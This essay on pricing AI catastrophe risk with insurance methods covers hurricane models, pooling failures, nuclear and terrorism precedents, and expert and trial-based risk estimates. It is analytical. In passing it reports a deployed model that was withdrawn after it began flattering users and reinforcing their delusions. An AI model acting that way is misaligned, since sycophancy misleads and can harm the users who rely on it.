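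Reinsurers, which insure other insurers, also had little information on where the insured properties were and worked from total insured values for each state (Business Insurance's *Deadly windstorm Hurricane Andrew* (2022)). A state total does not show how much of the insured property lies in a storm's path.

Catastrophe modelling already offered another method. Karen Clark had founded the first catastrophe modelling company, Applied Insurance Research (AIR), in 1987, according to Business Insurance's *Cat models moved from sidelines to central underwriting position*. Within hours of Andrew's landfall, AIR estimated that insured losses could reach $13 billion (Churney and Ma (2012)). It faxed the figure to its clients, whose reactions ranged from "skepticism to outrage" (Business Insurance (2012)). The final insured losses were even higher, and reinsurers and then ordinary insurers adopted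 the models.

Much of this history comes from people who sold the models, but the $13 billion estimate was still impressive. It tested only half the method, however, because AIR made it after Andrew had landed, when everyone knew where the storm had struck and roughly how strong it was. The estimate showed that modellers could work out the damage from a given storm. It gave little evidence that they knew how often such storms would come, which an insurer also needs to know to set a price.

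### How a catastrophe model works

A hurricane model combines four kinds of information:

- Events: thousands of simulated storms, each with a path, wind speeds and a yearly rate. Modellers derive these from past storms and the physics of the atmosphere, so the set includes storms that have never happened but could.
- Exposure: the location, construction and value of each insured building.
- Vulnerability: curves that relate the wind speed at a building to the share of its value that the wind is likely to destroy.
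- Financial terms: the deductibles, limits and reinsurance contracts that determine who pays for the damage.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a simulated storm brings winds of 130 miles an hour to a wooden house worth $300,000. The vulnerability curve for wooden houses gives average damage of 20% at that speed, or $60,000. If the owner bears the first $5,000, the insurer pays $55,000. The computer repeats the calculation for every insured building in the storm's path and adds up the results to get the insurer's loss from that storm. It then does the same for every other simulated storm.

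The output is a table of events, each with a yearly rate and a loss. Real tables have many thousands of rows, but three rows are enough to show how insurers use the tables.

| Event | Yearly rate | Loss | Contribution to average annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate storm | 0.1 | $0.1 billion | $10 million |
| Severe storm | 0.01 | $5 billion | $50 million |
| Extreme storm | 0.001 | $100 billion | $100 million |
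| Total | 0.111 | | $160 million |

The average annual loss is the expected loss for one year. Here it is $160 million, and 62.5% of it comes from a storm that strikes about once in a thousand years. An insurer's own claims over ten years would most likely include neither of the two larger storms and average about $10 million a year.

### Three ways to describe the tail

An insurer that charged exactly $160 million a year would need 625 years to collect the cost of one extreme storm, so it also needs to know how bad a single year could be. It uses an exceedance curve, which gives the probability that a year's losses will reach or exceed each amount. If storms occur independently, the chance of at least one storm of a given size or larger in a year is 1 − e^(−r), where r is the combined yearly rate of all such storms.

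| Loss | Combined rate of storms this costly | Chance of reaching it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| $0.1 billion | 0.111 | 10.5% |
| $5 billion | 0.011 | 1.1% |
| $100 billion | 0.001 | 0.1% |

Kaplan and Garrick wanted to use this kind of curve instead of a single average, but insurers often reduce it to one number, the probable maximum loss. This is the loss that a company has only a small chance of exceeding in a year, commonly 1 in 100 or 1 in 250. In this example, the 1-in-100-year loss is $5 billion, because the chance of losing more than that is 0.1%.

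The term "probable maximum loss" is misleading because a loss that large is unlikely and larger ones are possible. It also doesn't measure how severe losses beyond the chosen point could be. If the extreme storm cost $1 trillion instead of $100 billion, the 1-in-100-year and 1-in-250-year losses would both still be $5 billion.

Tail value at risk corrects this by averaging the losses in the worst years. Of the worst 1% of years, about a tenth contain the extreme storm and the others contain the severe one, so the average is

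(0.1% × $100 billion + 0.9% × $5 billion) / 1% = $14.5 billion

If the extreme storm cost $1 trillion, tail value at risk would rise to about $104.5 billion. But its accuracy depends on the rate in the bottom row of the event table. If that rate were 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000, with the storm's original cost unchanged, tail value at risk would be about $24 billion and the average annual loss $260 million. A century of records is too short to show which rate is correct.

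Insurers can also misread a probable maximum loss as a safe upper limit. PropertyCasualty360's *Are Insurers Prepared for Hurricane Andrew II?* (2016) called a storm like Andrew South Florida's one-in-100-year event and warned that a direct hit on Miami by such a storm would probably cost the industry over $200 billion and exceed many companies' probable maximum losses. This could happen even if the models are right, because a storm that strong could land at many places on the coast. An insurer with most of its insured houses in one city would therefore suffer its worst loss much less often than once a century.

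### When pooling fails

Insurance works because total losses across many customers are easier to predict than one customer's losses. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays $10 million a year on average and more than $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If every company relies on the same AI model, and only a failure of that model can cause the loss, the average is still $10 million. But each year the insurer now has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $1 billion. This is an extreme case of accumulation risk, and selling more such policies increases the possible loss.

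Much weaker links also matter. If σ is the standard deviation of the loss on one policy and ρ is the correlation between any two policies, the standard deviation of the average loss over n policies is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If claims are uncorrelated, the standard deviation of the average claim per policy shrinks towards zero as the insurer sells more policies. With a correlation of 0.01, it cannot fall below a tenth of σ, the standard deviation for a single policy, however many policies the insurer sells. For the 1,000 companies, that correlation raises the standard deviation of the total from about $3 million to more than $10 million. An insurer could easily overlook it, because in most years the claims would look independent.

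When losses have heavy tails, pooling can fail to reduce an insurer's risk even if the losses are independent. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that with sufficiently heavy tails, each new policy adds exposure to catastrophe faster than it adds premium. Whether this is true depends on the tail exponent a. If losses follow a Pareto distribution, doubling the number of policies doubles premium income but multiplies the cost of a very bad year by about 2^(1/a). With a = 1.2, that cost rises 1.8-fold, so pooling still helps a little. With a = 0.55, the value that Wheatley and colleagues estimated for nuclear accidents, it rises 3.5-fold, and two insurers with such risks would be safer apart than merged. Pooling stops helping at a = 1, where the mean loss becomes infinite.

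Insurers keep their expected losses finite by capping what they pay. Wheatley and colleagues calculated that if no nuclear accident can cost more than Fukushima, the expected loss worldwide is $1.5 billion a year, with a standard deviation of $8 billion. A policy limit has the same effect for the insurer, but it doesn't reduce the accident's cost, and someone else pays whatever exceeds the limit.

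### How well have insurers priced other catastrophes?

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews how insurers have handled terrorism, pandemics, cyberattacks and nuclear accidents. Trout concludes that insurers are fairly good at pricing "known unknowns", risks that they recognise but can't measure precisely, and bad at handling "unknown unknowns", which they haven't considered. Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and is the lead author of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*.

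Before 11 September 2001, American insurers failed to price the risk of terrorism. They typically included it in commercial policies at no extra cost, even after earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The 9/11 attacks then caused about $80 billion in damage, of which $32.5 billion was insured. Insurers responded by excluding terrorism or raising prices sharply, and the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. Because loans and leases often required insurance, the loss of cover grounded aircraft and halted building projects until the government stepped in.

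Clauset and Woodard later estimated an 11% to 35% chance of an attack at least as deadly as 9/11 over four decades, so the risk could be partly calculated. Their method came too late for insurers in 2001, and deaths are an imperfect guide to insured losses. Still, insurers were unaware of the risk partly because they hadn't looked for evidence of it in data on smaller attacks.

Life insurers had already modelled epidemics before COVID-19 and coped fairly well. Insurers that covered businesses for interruptions lost heavily, because they had not foreseen long lockdowns and because courts ruled that some policies covered pandemics the insurers thought they had excluded. Life insurers probably did better because they had considered what an epidemic would do to their policies, not because they had better data on rare diseases.

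Cyber insurers' estimates are harder to judge. In 2017, the WannaCry attack caused about $60 million in insured losses, and NotPetya caused about $3 billion. Trout notes that American cyber insurers nonetheless paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in claims that year, below the usual target of 40% to 60%. Payouts rose sharply in 2020 and 2021 and then fell back. Trout attributes the rise to criminals exploiting the pandemic, and infers that insurers have priced catastrophic cyber risk fairly well.

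That inference is too generous, partly because much of NotPetya's cost fell on property policies and so didn't appear in the cyber figures. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion under its property policies. Cyber policies also exclude or tightly limit many catastrophes, as Trout acknowledges. Most importantly, an insurer would expect years of good profits before a rare disaster whether or not it had charged enough. Florida's insurers collected premiums through many quiet years, then paid out more for Andrew than they had made in the previous 20 (PropertyCasualty360 (2012)). Researchers have also fitted very heavy tails to data breaches, which is another reason to distrust a short run of profits.

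### Did nuclear insurers know better than the government?

Nuclear power is the most encouraging precedent. American insurers formed a pool to cover reactors in the 1950s, when they had almost no accidents to learn from. The pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those it considers riskier. According to Trout, its premiums implied about one serious accident in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for a year). The Rasmussen Report, an official 1975 study, had estimated one in 20,000. Trout says later experience showed that the insurers were more accurate.

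The insurers never published the figure of 1 in 400. An analyst has to work backwards to it from what they charged. In 1981, for example, they sold $300 million of property cover for between $1 million and $1.75 million a reactor. If 30% of the premium went on expenses, and three-quarters of the rest paid for total losses, the cheapest policy implied a total loss every

$300 million / ($1 million × 0.7 × 0.75) ≈ 571 reactor-years

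and the dearest one every 327. Insurers may also add a margin for bearing such a large risk, in which case the probability they had in mind was lower than the premium suggests.

The accident at Three Mile Island happened in 1979, after the official study but before these premiums were set. By then, large American water-cooled reactors had run for a little over 400 reactor-years with one accident of that severity, so the insurers could have arrived at 1 in 400 by dividing accidents by reactor-years. Their estimate was more accurate than the study's for reactors of that period, but they may have only learned from the accident rather than foreseen it.

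Trout's evidence for the later comparison is *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident*, a memo by Taylor (1992), a senior official at the US nuclear regulator. Taylor reports that the danger had fallen since the 1970s, but warns of "large uncertainties" in its absolute level and makes no comparison with insurers. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* counts three to five accidents with core damage worldwide in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, or one per 2,000 to 5,000 reactor-years. By that measure, the insurers' figure was 5 to 12 times too high and the official one was 4 to 10 times too low.

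An insurer is more likely to survive overestimating a risk than underestimating it by the same factor. The nuclear insurers also kept their exposure small. Their maximum cover has barely grown since 1957 after adjusting for inflation, so they have shown that they can price part of the risk but have never had to price all of it.

### AI and the return of the state total

An AI catastrophe model would need the same four kinds of information as a hurricane model, but insurers have very little of each kind for AI.

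Insurers' estimates of AI losses are weakest on exposure, which should be the easiest part to improve. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that in March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was "silent", meaning that the policies neither mentioned AI nor excluded it. Insurers mostly can't see which models their customers use or what they use them for, as the Washington think tank CSIS points out in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Reinsurers were in roughly the same position in 1992, when they knew their total exposure in Florida but not the addresses of the insured properties.

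Insurers have more kinds of possible events to consider for AI than for hurricanes. The most obvious ones start at one of the three providers behind more than 80% of deployments. In 2025, for example, OpenAI changed its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, then withdrew the change about a week later because the model had begun to flatter users and reinforce their delusions. An event could also start at one of the three companies that supply about 60% of the cloud computing on which AI agents run. Even customers of different providers could have losses at the same time if a malicious instruction spread from agent to agent, or if a court ruling made many companies liable. In the 1980s, unexpected legal changes nearly brought down parts of the American liability insurance market.

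Some of these links are weaker than they look, because many developers keep a backup model from a rival provider and providers usually fix known flaws quickly. A backup is most useful when the first model stops working, because everyone notices, and less useful when that model keeps running but gives subtly wrong answers, because nobody knows to switch.

Vulnerability is the least understood part. A wooden house responds to wind in much the same way wherever it stands, but the same AI error could embarrass one company and bankrupt another, depending on what each allows the model to do. The financial terms may also be unclear, because insurers and their customers may disagree about whether an old policy covers a new kind of loss until a court decides.

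Insurers have responded by setting low limits and excluding AI. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording in the United States, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions that year, according to CSIS, and state regulators had approved over 80% of requests by April. Approval lets an insurer use an exclusion, so these figures don't show how many customers have lost cover. A few specialists sell policies written for AI, but they cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover in total.

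In 2025, an executive at the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could pay for a $400 million loss at one company, but not for an AI failure that caused thousands of losses at once. Each loss wouldn't have to be large, since ten thousand claims of $5 million each would come to $50 billion.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* forecasts that private insurers will provide virtually no cover for AI catastrophes with losses above $50 billion. The paper estimates American losses at about $150 billion from 9/11, in 2026 dollars, and about $20 trillion from COVID-19. Insurers' willingness to take on risk can change quickly, but even a $100 billion threshold would leave out an AI-assisted pandemic.

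### Who would pay for the rest?

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that the leading AI developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as owners of nuclear plants did after Three Mile Island. Because each member pays for the others' accidents, members have a strong reason to inspect one another, and they know the technology better than an outside insurer could. But a mutual with so few members can't spread a loss very far. If five developers shared a $100 billion loss equally, each would owe $20 billion. The developers would also tend to use similar methods, so they might discover the same flaw at the same time. A mutual's ability to prevent accidents is therefore a stronger argument for it than its ability to pay for them.

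Catastrophe bonds would bring in outside money. Investors receive high interest but lose some or all of their investment if a specified disaster occurs, and the insurer uses that money to pay claims. Fortune's *A New Way to Bet on Disasters* (1997) describes how catastrophe models helped create this market after Hurricane Andrew by letting investors estimate their odds. AI bonds would lack such a model. Hurricane bonds also attract investors because hurricanes rarely bring down the stock market. AI bonds might lack this advantage, because AI companies now account for so much of the market's value that a serious AI disaster could hit an investor's shares and bonds together. Even in cyber insurance, catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover.

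Governments can back losses that private insurers do not cover. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, private insurers now cover roughly the first $500 million of damage from an American nuclear accident, reactor owners collectively cover about the next $13 billion, and the government backs the rest. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes borrowing from this system for AI. Developers of the most advanced models would have to carry insurance and would be liable for catastrophes up to a limit, even if no one could prove negligence. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar backstop and introduce it in stages.

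A free government guarantee would encourage companies to take more risks, because taxpayers would bear the worst losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes the federal terrorism programme that followed 9/11 as a straight subsidy and cites evidence that it had this effect. It proposes letting the government charge for AI cover and attach safety conditions. But a fair price depends on the chance of a rare catastrophe, which past averages do not show. Suppose the government covers losses between $50 billion and $100 billion. If a $100 billion event has a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, the fair price is $50 million a year. If the chance is 1 in 100, it is $500 million. A safety condition, such as requiring agents to have an emergency shutdown, is useful at either price.

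### What carries over from storms to AI

Hurricane modellers have more than a century of storm records and a good understanding of the physics, so they can simulate a storm that has never occurred and have reason to believe that it could. Nobody has comparable equations for how AI systems fail or how people misuse them. AI systems also change within months, whereas the winds that damaged a roof in 1992 would damage the same roof today.

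Unlike storms, attackers adapt to defences. An attacker who finds one company well protected may look for another, so a defence can move a loss without preventing it. An attacker may also deliberately choose the target where a single failure would do the most damage. Modellers of terrorism have faced this problem since 2001. According to Trout, underwriters consider these models very uncertain but better than nothing.

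The insurance practice that carries over best is separating how often an event happens from what it would cost. An insurer can ask its customers which major AI provider they use without knowing the chance that the provider will fail for three days. It can then calculate its loss from such a failure and limit its exposure if that loss is too high. Insurers could not have known that a major hurricane would strike in 1992, but they could have counted the houses they insured in south Florida, and that alone would have corrected much of their error about Andrew.

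An insurer's model still doesn't measure harm to society, because it counts only the money that insurers would pay. Suppose the insurer in the event table caps its payments at $10 billion a storm. The extreme storm then contributes only $10 million a year to the insurer's average annual loss, which falls from $160 million to $70 million. The storm's share of that loss drops from 62.5% to 14%, so it goes from the insurer's largest risk to one of its smallest, even though it would be just as destructive as before.

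Insured losses can be much smaller than total losses. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. Early estimates of the insured loss ranged from $400 million to $1.5 billion, while *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts the total American loss in the tens of billions. Deaths, damaged institutions and harm to people without insurance may never lead to a claim.

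Insurers may exclude a risk without expecting a large loss from it. According to CSIS, generative AI fails three of the nine tests in a standard framework for deciding whether a risk is insurable. These tests concern the size of the largest possible loss, how often losses occur, and how much the customer knows that the insurer doesn't. CSIS considers the insurer's lack of information the most fundamental problem. An insurer might therefore refuse to cover a fairly harmless AI product because it can't distinguish that product from a dangerous one.

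In the 1990s, insurers excluded losses from the Y2K bug, which people feared would crash computers at the start of 2000. The damage turned out to be slight, perhaps partly because the exclusions pushed customers to repair their software. Insurers did not have similar worries about terrorism, and they were still covering it at no extra charge in the summer of 2001, shortly before the September 11 attacks.

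## Can the chance of an AI catastrophe be estimated before one has happened?

Without a record of losses or a physical model of how AI fails, an analyst can still estimate the chance of a catastrophe from its possible causes. The analyst describes one route to disaster as a series of events, estimates the probability of each event given the earlier ones, and multiplies the probabilities. Nuclear engineers have done this for decades, and Kaplan and Garrick's list of scenarios rests on the same idea. The method always produces a number, but that number may depend mostly on the events people know least about.

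### From attackers to damage

One of the first detailed attempts for AI comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. One model covers ransomware attacks on small companies, in which criminals steal a firm's files, lock the originals and demand payment. Like the other eight, it has four factors:

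expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The table shows how the factors combine, using invented numbers.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 150 |
| Attempts per attacker in a year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 7.5% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.5 million |
| Expected yearly damage | $100 million | $506 million |

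No factor rises by more than half, yet the expected damage is five times as high. Errors multiply in the same way, so an analyst who overestimates every factor by half will overestimate the expected damage by a factor of five.

Murray and colleagues calculate an attack's chance of success by multiplying the chances of success at each step. They take the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics, and assume that the attacker has to succeed at all of them. If three steps succeed 50%, 40% and 25% of the time, given success at the step before, the whole attack succeeds 5% of the time. If AI raised only the last figure, to 37.5%, the total would rise to 7.5%. Estimating each step separately helps defenders see which one to protect.

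To find out what AI adds, the researchers first estimated each factor for a world in which attackers get no real benefit from AI, using police, industry and press data mostly from before criminals used AI widely. They then chose two sets of test problems, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws), and asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system able to solve a given problem. The researchers can use the answers to link a test score to an amount of damage and to make forecasts for systems that don't exist yet, which they couldn't do from records of past losses.

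Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the researchers approached agreed to take part. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence that the true value lay in that range. They discussed their answers in a workshop and then revised them. The small-company ransomware model alone required about 50 estimates from each expert, so for the other eight models the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

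In the last stage, a computer simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. After many repetitions, the results form a distribution of expected yearly damage.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available in October 2025 raised the expected damage, and an AI able to solve the hardest test problems raised it further. At least six of those seven results rely on simulated experts, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They also assumed that attackers could get around any safeguards, and they left out new defences. The estimates would be too high if safeguards stopped some attackers or new defences reduced the damage.

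The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100% while a damage estimate has no upper limit. On average, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts', but their quantities were up to 70% lower. For total risk, the human experts' estimate of AI's effect could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'. This disagreement about quantities makes the risk of catastrophe hard to estimate, because a heavy tail would most likely appear in the damage per attack.

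The two scenarios in which AI seemed to reduce the damage, ransomware against large companies and state espionage, show how much depends on the top of the range. The simulated experts thought that current AI would get in the way of skilled attackers, which may be true. But they also gave narrower ranges than the estimates without AI. For quantities, the researchers used a distribution whose mean is

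(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If an attack most likely costs $1 million but could cost anything from nothing to $50 million, the expected damage is $9 million. Lowering the top of the range to $8 million cuts the expected damage to $2 million, even though the best guess is still $1 million.

### Does expected damage hide the tail?

An expected loss includes the tail in principle, but it doesn't show how much of the loss comes from there. Suppose one expert is certain that AI will cause 1,000 attacks a year costing $100,000 each. Another is certain that it will cause no ordinary attacks but has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster. Both expect $100 million a year, so a simulation would give the same result for both, with no spread. The spread in SaferAI's results measures how unsure the experts are about the average, not how bad a single year could be.

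*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on method, states its aim as supporting claims such as an X% probability of more than $Y in annual cyber damage. But the cyber models support a claim about whether the *expected* damage exceeds $Y. For the second expert above, the chance that expected damage exceeds $1 billion is zero, while the chance that actual damage does is 1 in 1,000.

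The researchers' distribution for quantities also has a fixed maximum, so it can't represent a true power law. Murray and colleagues acknowledge most of this problem. They think that damage per attack is probably heavy-tailed, that people find it hard to judge extremes intuitively, and that modelling the tail separately would be more accurate. They add that decision-makers may prefer the probability of exceeding a given loss, which an insurer's exceedance curve shows. Fixing the problem therefore wouldn't require a new method, but the experts would have to answer harder questions.

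An average can conceal how deadly a rare biological attack would be. In *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti considers AI that enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza and also helps them plan an attack. He estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. That works out to about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000 divided by the added 0.85%), although 99 years out of 100 would pass without one.

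### Rough bands and borrowed distributions

Precise estimates may not be possible. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) builds on methods from nuclear power and aerospace but replaces point estimates with bands, each roughly a factor of ten wide. An assessor searches systematically for hazards in a model's capabilities, knowledge and access, traces how each could lead to harm, and records the evidence and assumptions behind each band. The results go into a report card that others can check.

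Older methods of estimating risk don't transfer directly to AI, because nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. For a power grid, an engineer can look up how often the generators, lines and breakers each fail and combine the rates. An AI system may also fail in ways its designers never anticipated, like a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

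Giving a range of probabilities avoids false precision, but ranges widen quickly when multiplied together. The formula suggested in Murray and colleagues' methodology paper multiplies the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it does, and the chance that harm follows. Suppose an assessor puts the first between 10% and 100% and each of the others between 1% and 10%. The product lies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, so a $100 billion event adds between $1 million and $1 billion to the expected loss. That range may be narrow enough to rank this danger against others, but it is too wide to determine whether the danger is acceptable. By comparison, American aviation rules require failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

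The lookalike method, which borrows a loss distribution from a similar technology, avoids some of this guesswork for everyday losses. Perrier tried it on an imaginary delivery business that uses AI to forecast demand, pick goods in a warehouse and deliver them. In one simulation, replacing all three human-run stages with AI cut the average cost from 12.97 to 11.83 units but raised the average of the worst 5% of outcomes from 50 to 63. Critics of average-use assessment worry about this pattern, but the simulation isn't evidence for it, because Perrier built it in by giving the AI stages a small chance of extreme failure. In a second simulation that linked the stages differently, AI raised the average cost as well.

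One of the borrowed distributions also makes the supposedly extreme forecasting errors smaller than the ordinary ones, the opposite of what Perrier intended. The extreme errors average 3.7 percentage points, compared with about 8 for the ordinary ones. The best argument for writing assumptions down, as Perrier does, is that anyone can then spot problems like this.

### Asking experts directly

Analysts can also ask people directly how likely a catastrophe is, without working through the chain of causes. The largest recent exercise, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, participants saw one another's answers and reasons and could revise their own. For each of 24 risks, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm in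 the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy.

If governments and companies continue as they are, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest estimates were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. With practical, cost-effective countermeasures, the experts still put five risks above 10% and all 24 at 5% or more.

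These numbers are alarming, but there are good reasons to discount them, including how the panel was recruited. The researchers could track 826 of their invitations, and 163 of those people took part. Others volunteered through a public form. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who worry about AI are more likely to volunteer for such a survey. Each expert also rated only the risks in their own field, where concern may be greatest.

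The categories also overlap. An AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon could count under each of the two highest risks. The researchers didn't ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and nobody can work it out from the separate answers. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If they all described the same few disasters, it could be as low as 21.5%.

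"Catastrophic" also covers harm that builds up without a sudden disaster. Environmental harm and unemployment are among the five risks that stayed above 10%, and both could pass $100 billion through millions of ordinary uses. The survey therefore includes some harm outside the tail, which a good study of average use would detect.

The estimate also depends on which average is used. Saeri and colleagues report means. If 80 experts out of 100 say 1% and the other 20 say 50%, the mean is 10.8% and the median is 1%. The mean reflects how worried the minority are, and they may know something, whereas the median would be 1% however high their estimates were. The experts surveyed disagreed most about catastrophic outcomes.

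The hardest objection to answer is that the experts' estimates may be poorly calibrated. Experts in a field often give extreme events much higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) do. Saeri and colleagues say their results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, but a platform could forecast 2% where the panel said 20% and still be within that range.

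For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. According to the institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, two measures together would bring the estimated risk back close to 0.3%. One is to keep the most advanced models closed and guard them against misuse. The other is to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

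Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but it had already done so. Their conditional forecast might still be sound, since they could misjudge the timing and still be right about the effects. Nobody will be able to check the forecast soon, because a decade without such an epidemic would be likely at either rate.

### How much does AI add?

A forecast of epidemics includes some that would happen without AI. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that a fair assessment should count only the marginal risk, the harm that a model adds beyond what people can already do with tools such as a search engine. If a model only repeats what is in a textbook, its marginal risk is zero. By that standard, the risk to attribute to AI in the epidemic study is the rise of 1.2 percentage points, not the full 1.5%.

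A model's marginal risk depends on which existing tools it is compared with. If each new model raises the chance of a disaster by 10% compared with the one before, every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, but after ten models the chance is 2.6 times as high. A developer can compare a model with its rivals to learn whether withholding it would help. But to measure how much AI as a whole has changed the risk, an analyst has to use a world without such models as the baseline, as SaferAI did.

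The best way to measure marginal risk is a controlled trial. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes one run in the summer of 2025 by Active Site, a nonprofit that tests AI in biology. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. A random half could use only the internet, while the others could also use several language models, some with their biological safeguards removed. In the internet-only group, 6.6% completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2% in the group with AI.

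That is roughly five people against four, so the trial couldn't detect a modest effect in either direction. By a standard calculation, the results are compatible with anything from AI lowering the success rate by about 10 percentage points to AI raising it by about 7. They count against the 10-point rise in Righetti's scenario, at least for novices using mid-2025 models. Today's models are far more capable, and results from a trial that takes months to run will always apply to older models.

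The trial also measured an average. It would take only one very able and determined person to cause a catastrophe, and the success rate among ordinary novices may be weak evidence of how much AI helps someone who is already close to succeeding. A trial designed to measure tail risk would recruit people with some training and compare the best results in each group, though it would need many more participants for those results to be informative.

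Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. The median forecast was 12% success with the internet alone and 27% with AI. Superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%, while virologists, who know the work best, were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. The epidemic study's participants had underestimated how well AI would do on a written test, but this group overestimated how much it would help in the lab. Experts therefore don't err consistently towards alarm or complacency, so shifting every forecast the same way won't correct their errors.

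After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their forecast of a large human-caused outbreak, nine raised it and the rest did not change it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a future trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without. In their view, a fivefold gain in laboratory skill would roughly double the risk, presumably because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and a way to spread the disease.

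The table compares the main forecasts. Their events differ too much for anyone to average them.

| Source | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic harm from AI-related weapons and cyberattacks within five years | 21% (mean) |
| *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths, in 2028 | 0.3%, or 1.5% with more capable AI (median expert) |
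| Parry and colleagues | Human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, in 2028 | 0.3% before the trial's results, 0.2% after (median) |
| *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* | Epidemic caused by a lone attacker, in any year | 0.15%, or 1.0% with more capable AI |

Cyberattacks should be easier to study because researchers can attack test networks without endangering anyone. But Murray and colleagues point out that nobody can run a realistic trial comparing how well a top intelligence agency spies on a government with and without AI. Estimating the risk from the most serious attackers still requires asking experts.

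### How developers judge the tail

AI developers have to decide whether to release a model before better forecasts are available. Their safety frameworks usually begin by defining which harms are severe enough to matter. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, for instance, set the threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is far above the 50 deaths or injuries in California's SB 53. A severity threshold focuses attention on tail harms, but it doesn't specify how probable such a harm must be before the company has to act.

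Most frameworks use rules about capability, which companies can apply without estimating any probabilities. If tests show that a model can do something dangerous, the company adds a safeguard. According to Murray and colleagues, however, a company that never measures risk can't tell how much a safeguard reduces it, or whether the reduction is enough.

Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, prefer to sort models by the probability and severity of harm where possible. For example, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. They consider cybersecurity the most promising place to start, because AI will probably cause small, well-documented losses before it causes large ones. For other dangers, including loss of control over an AI system, they concede that estimates can have "unacceptably large error bars." A company that can't tell a 0.1% chance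 from a 10% chance would get little use from a 1% limit. For these dangers, they recommend judging by scenarios instead.

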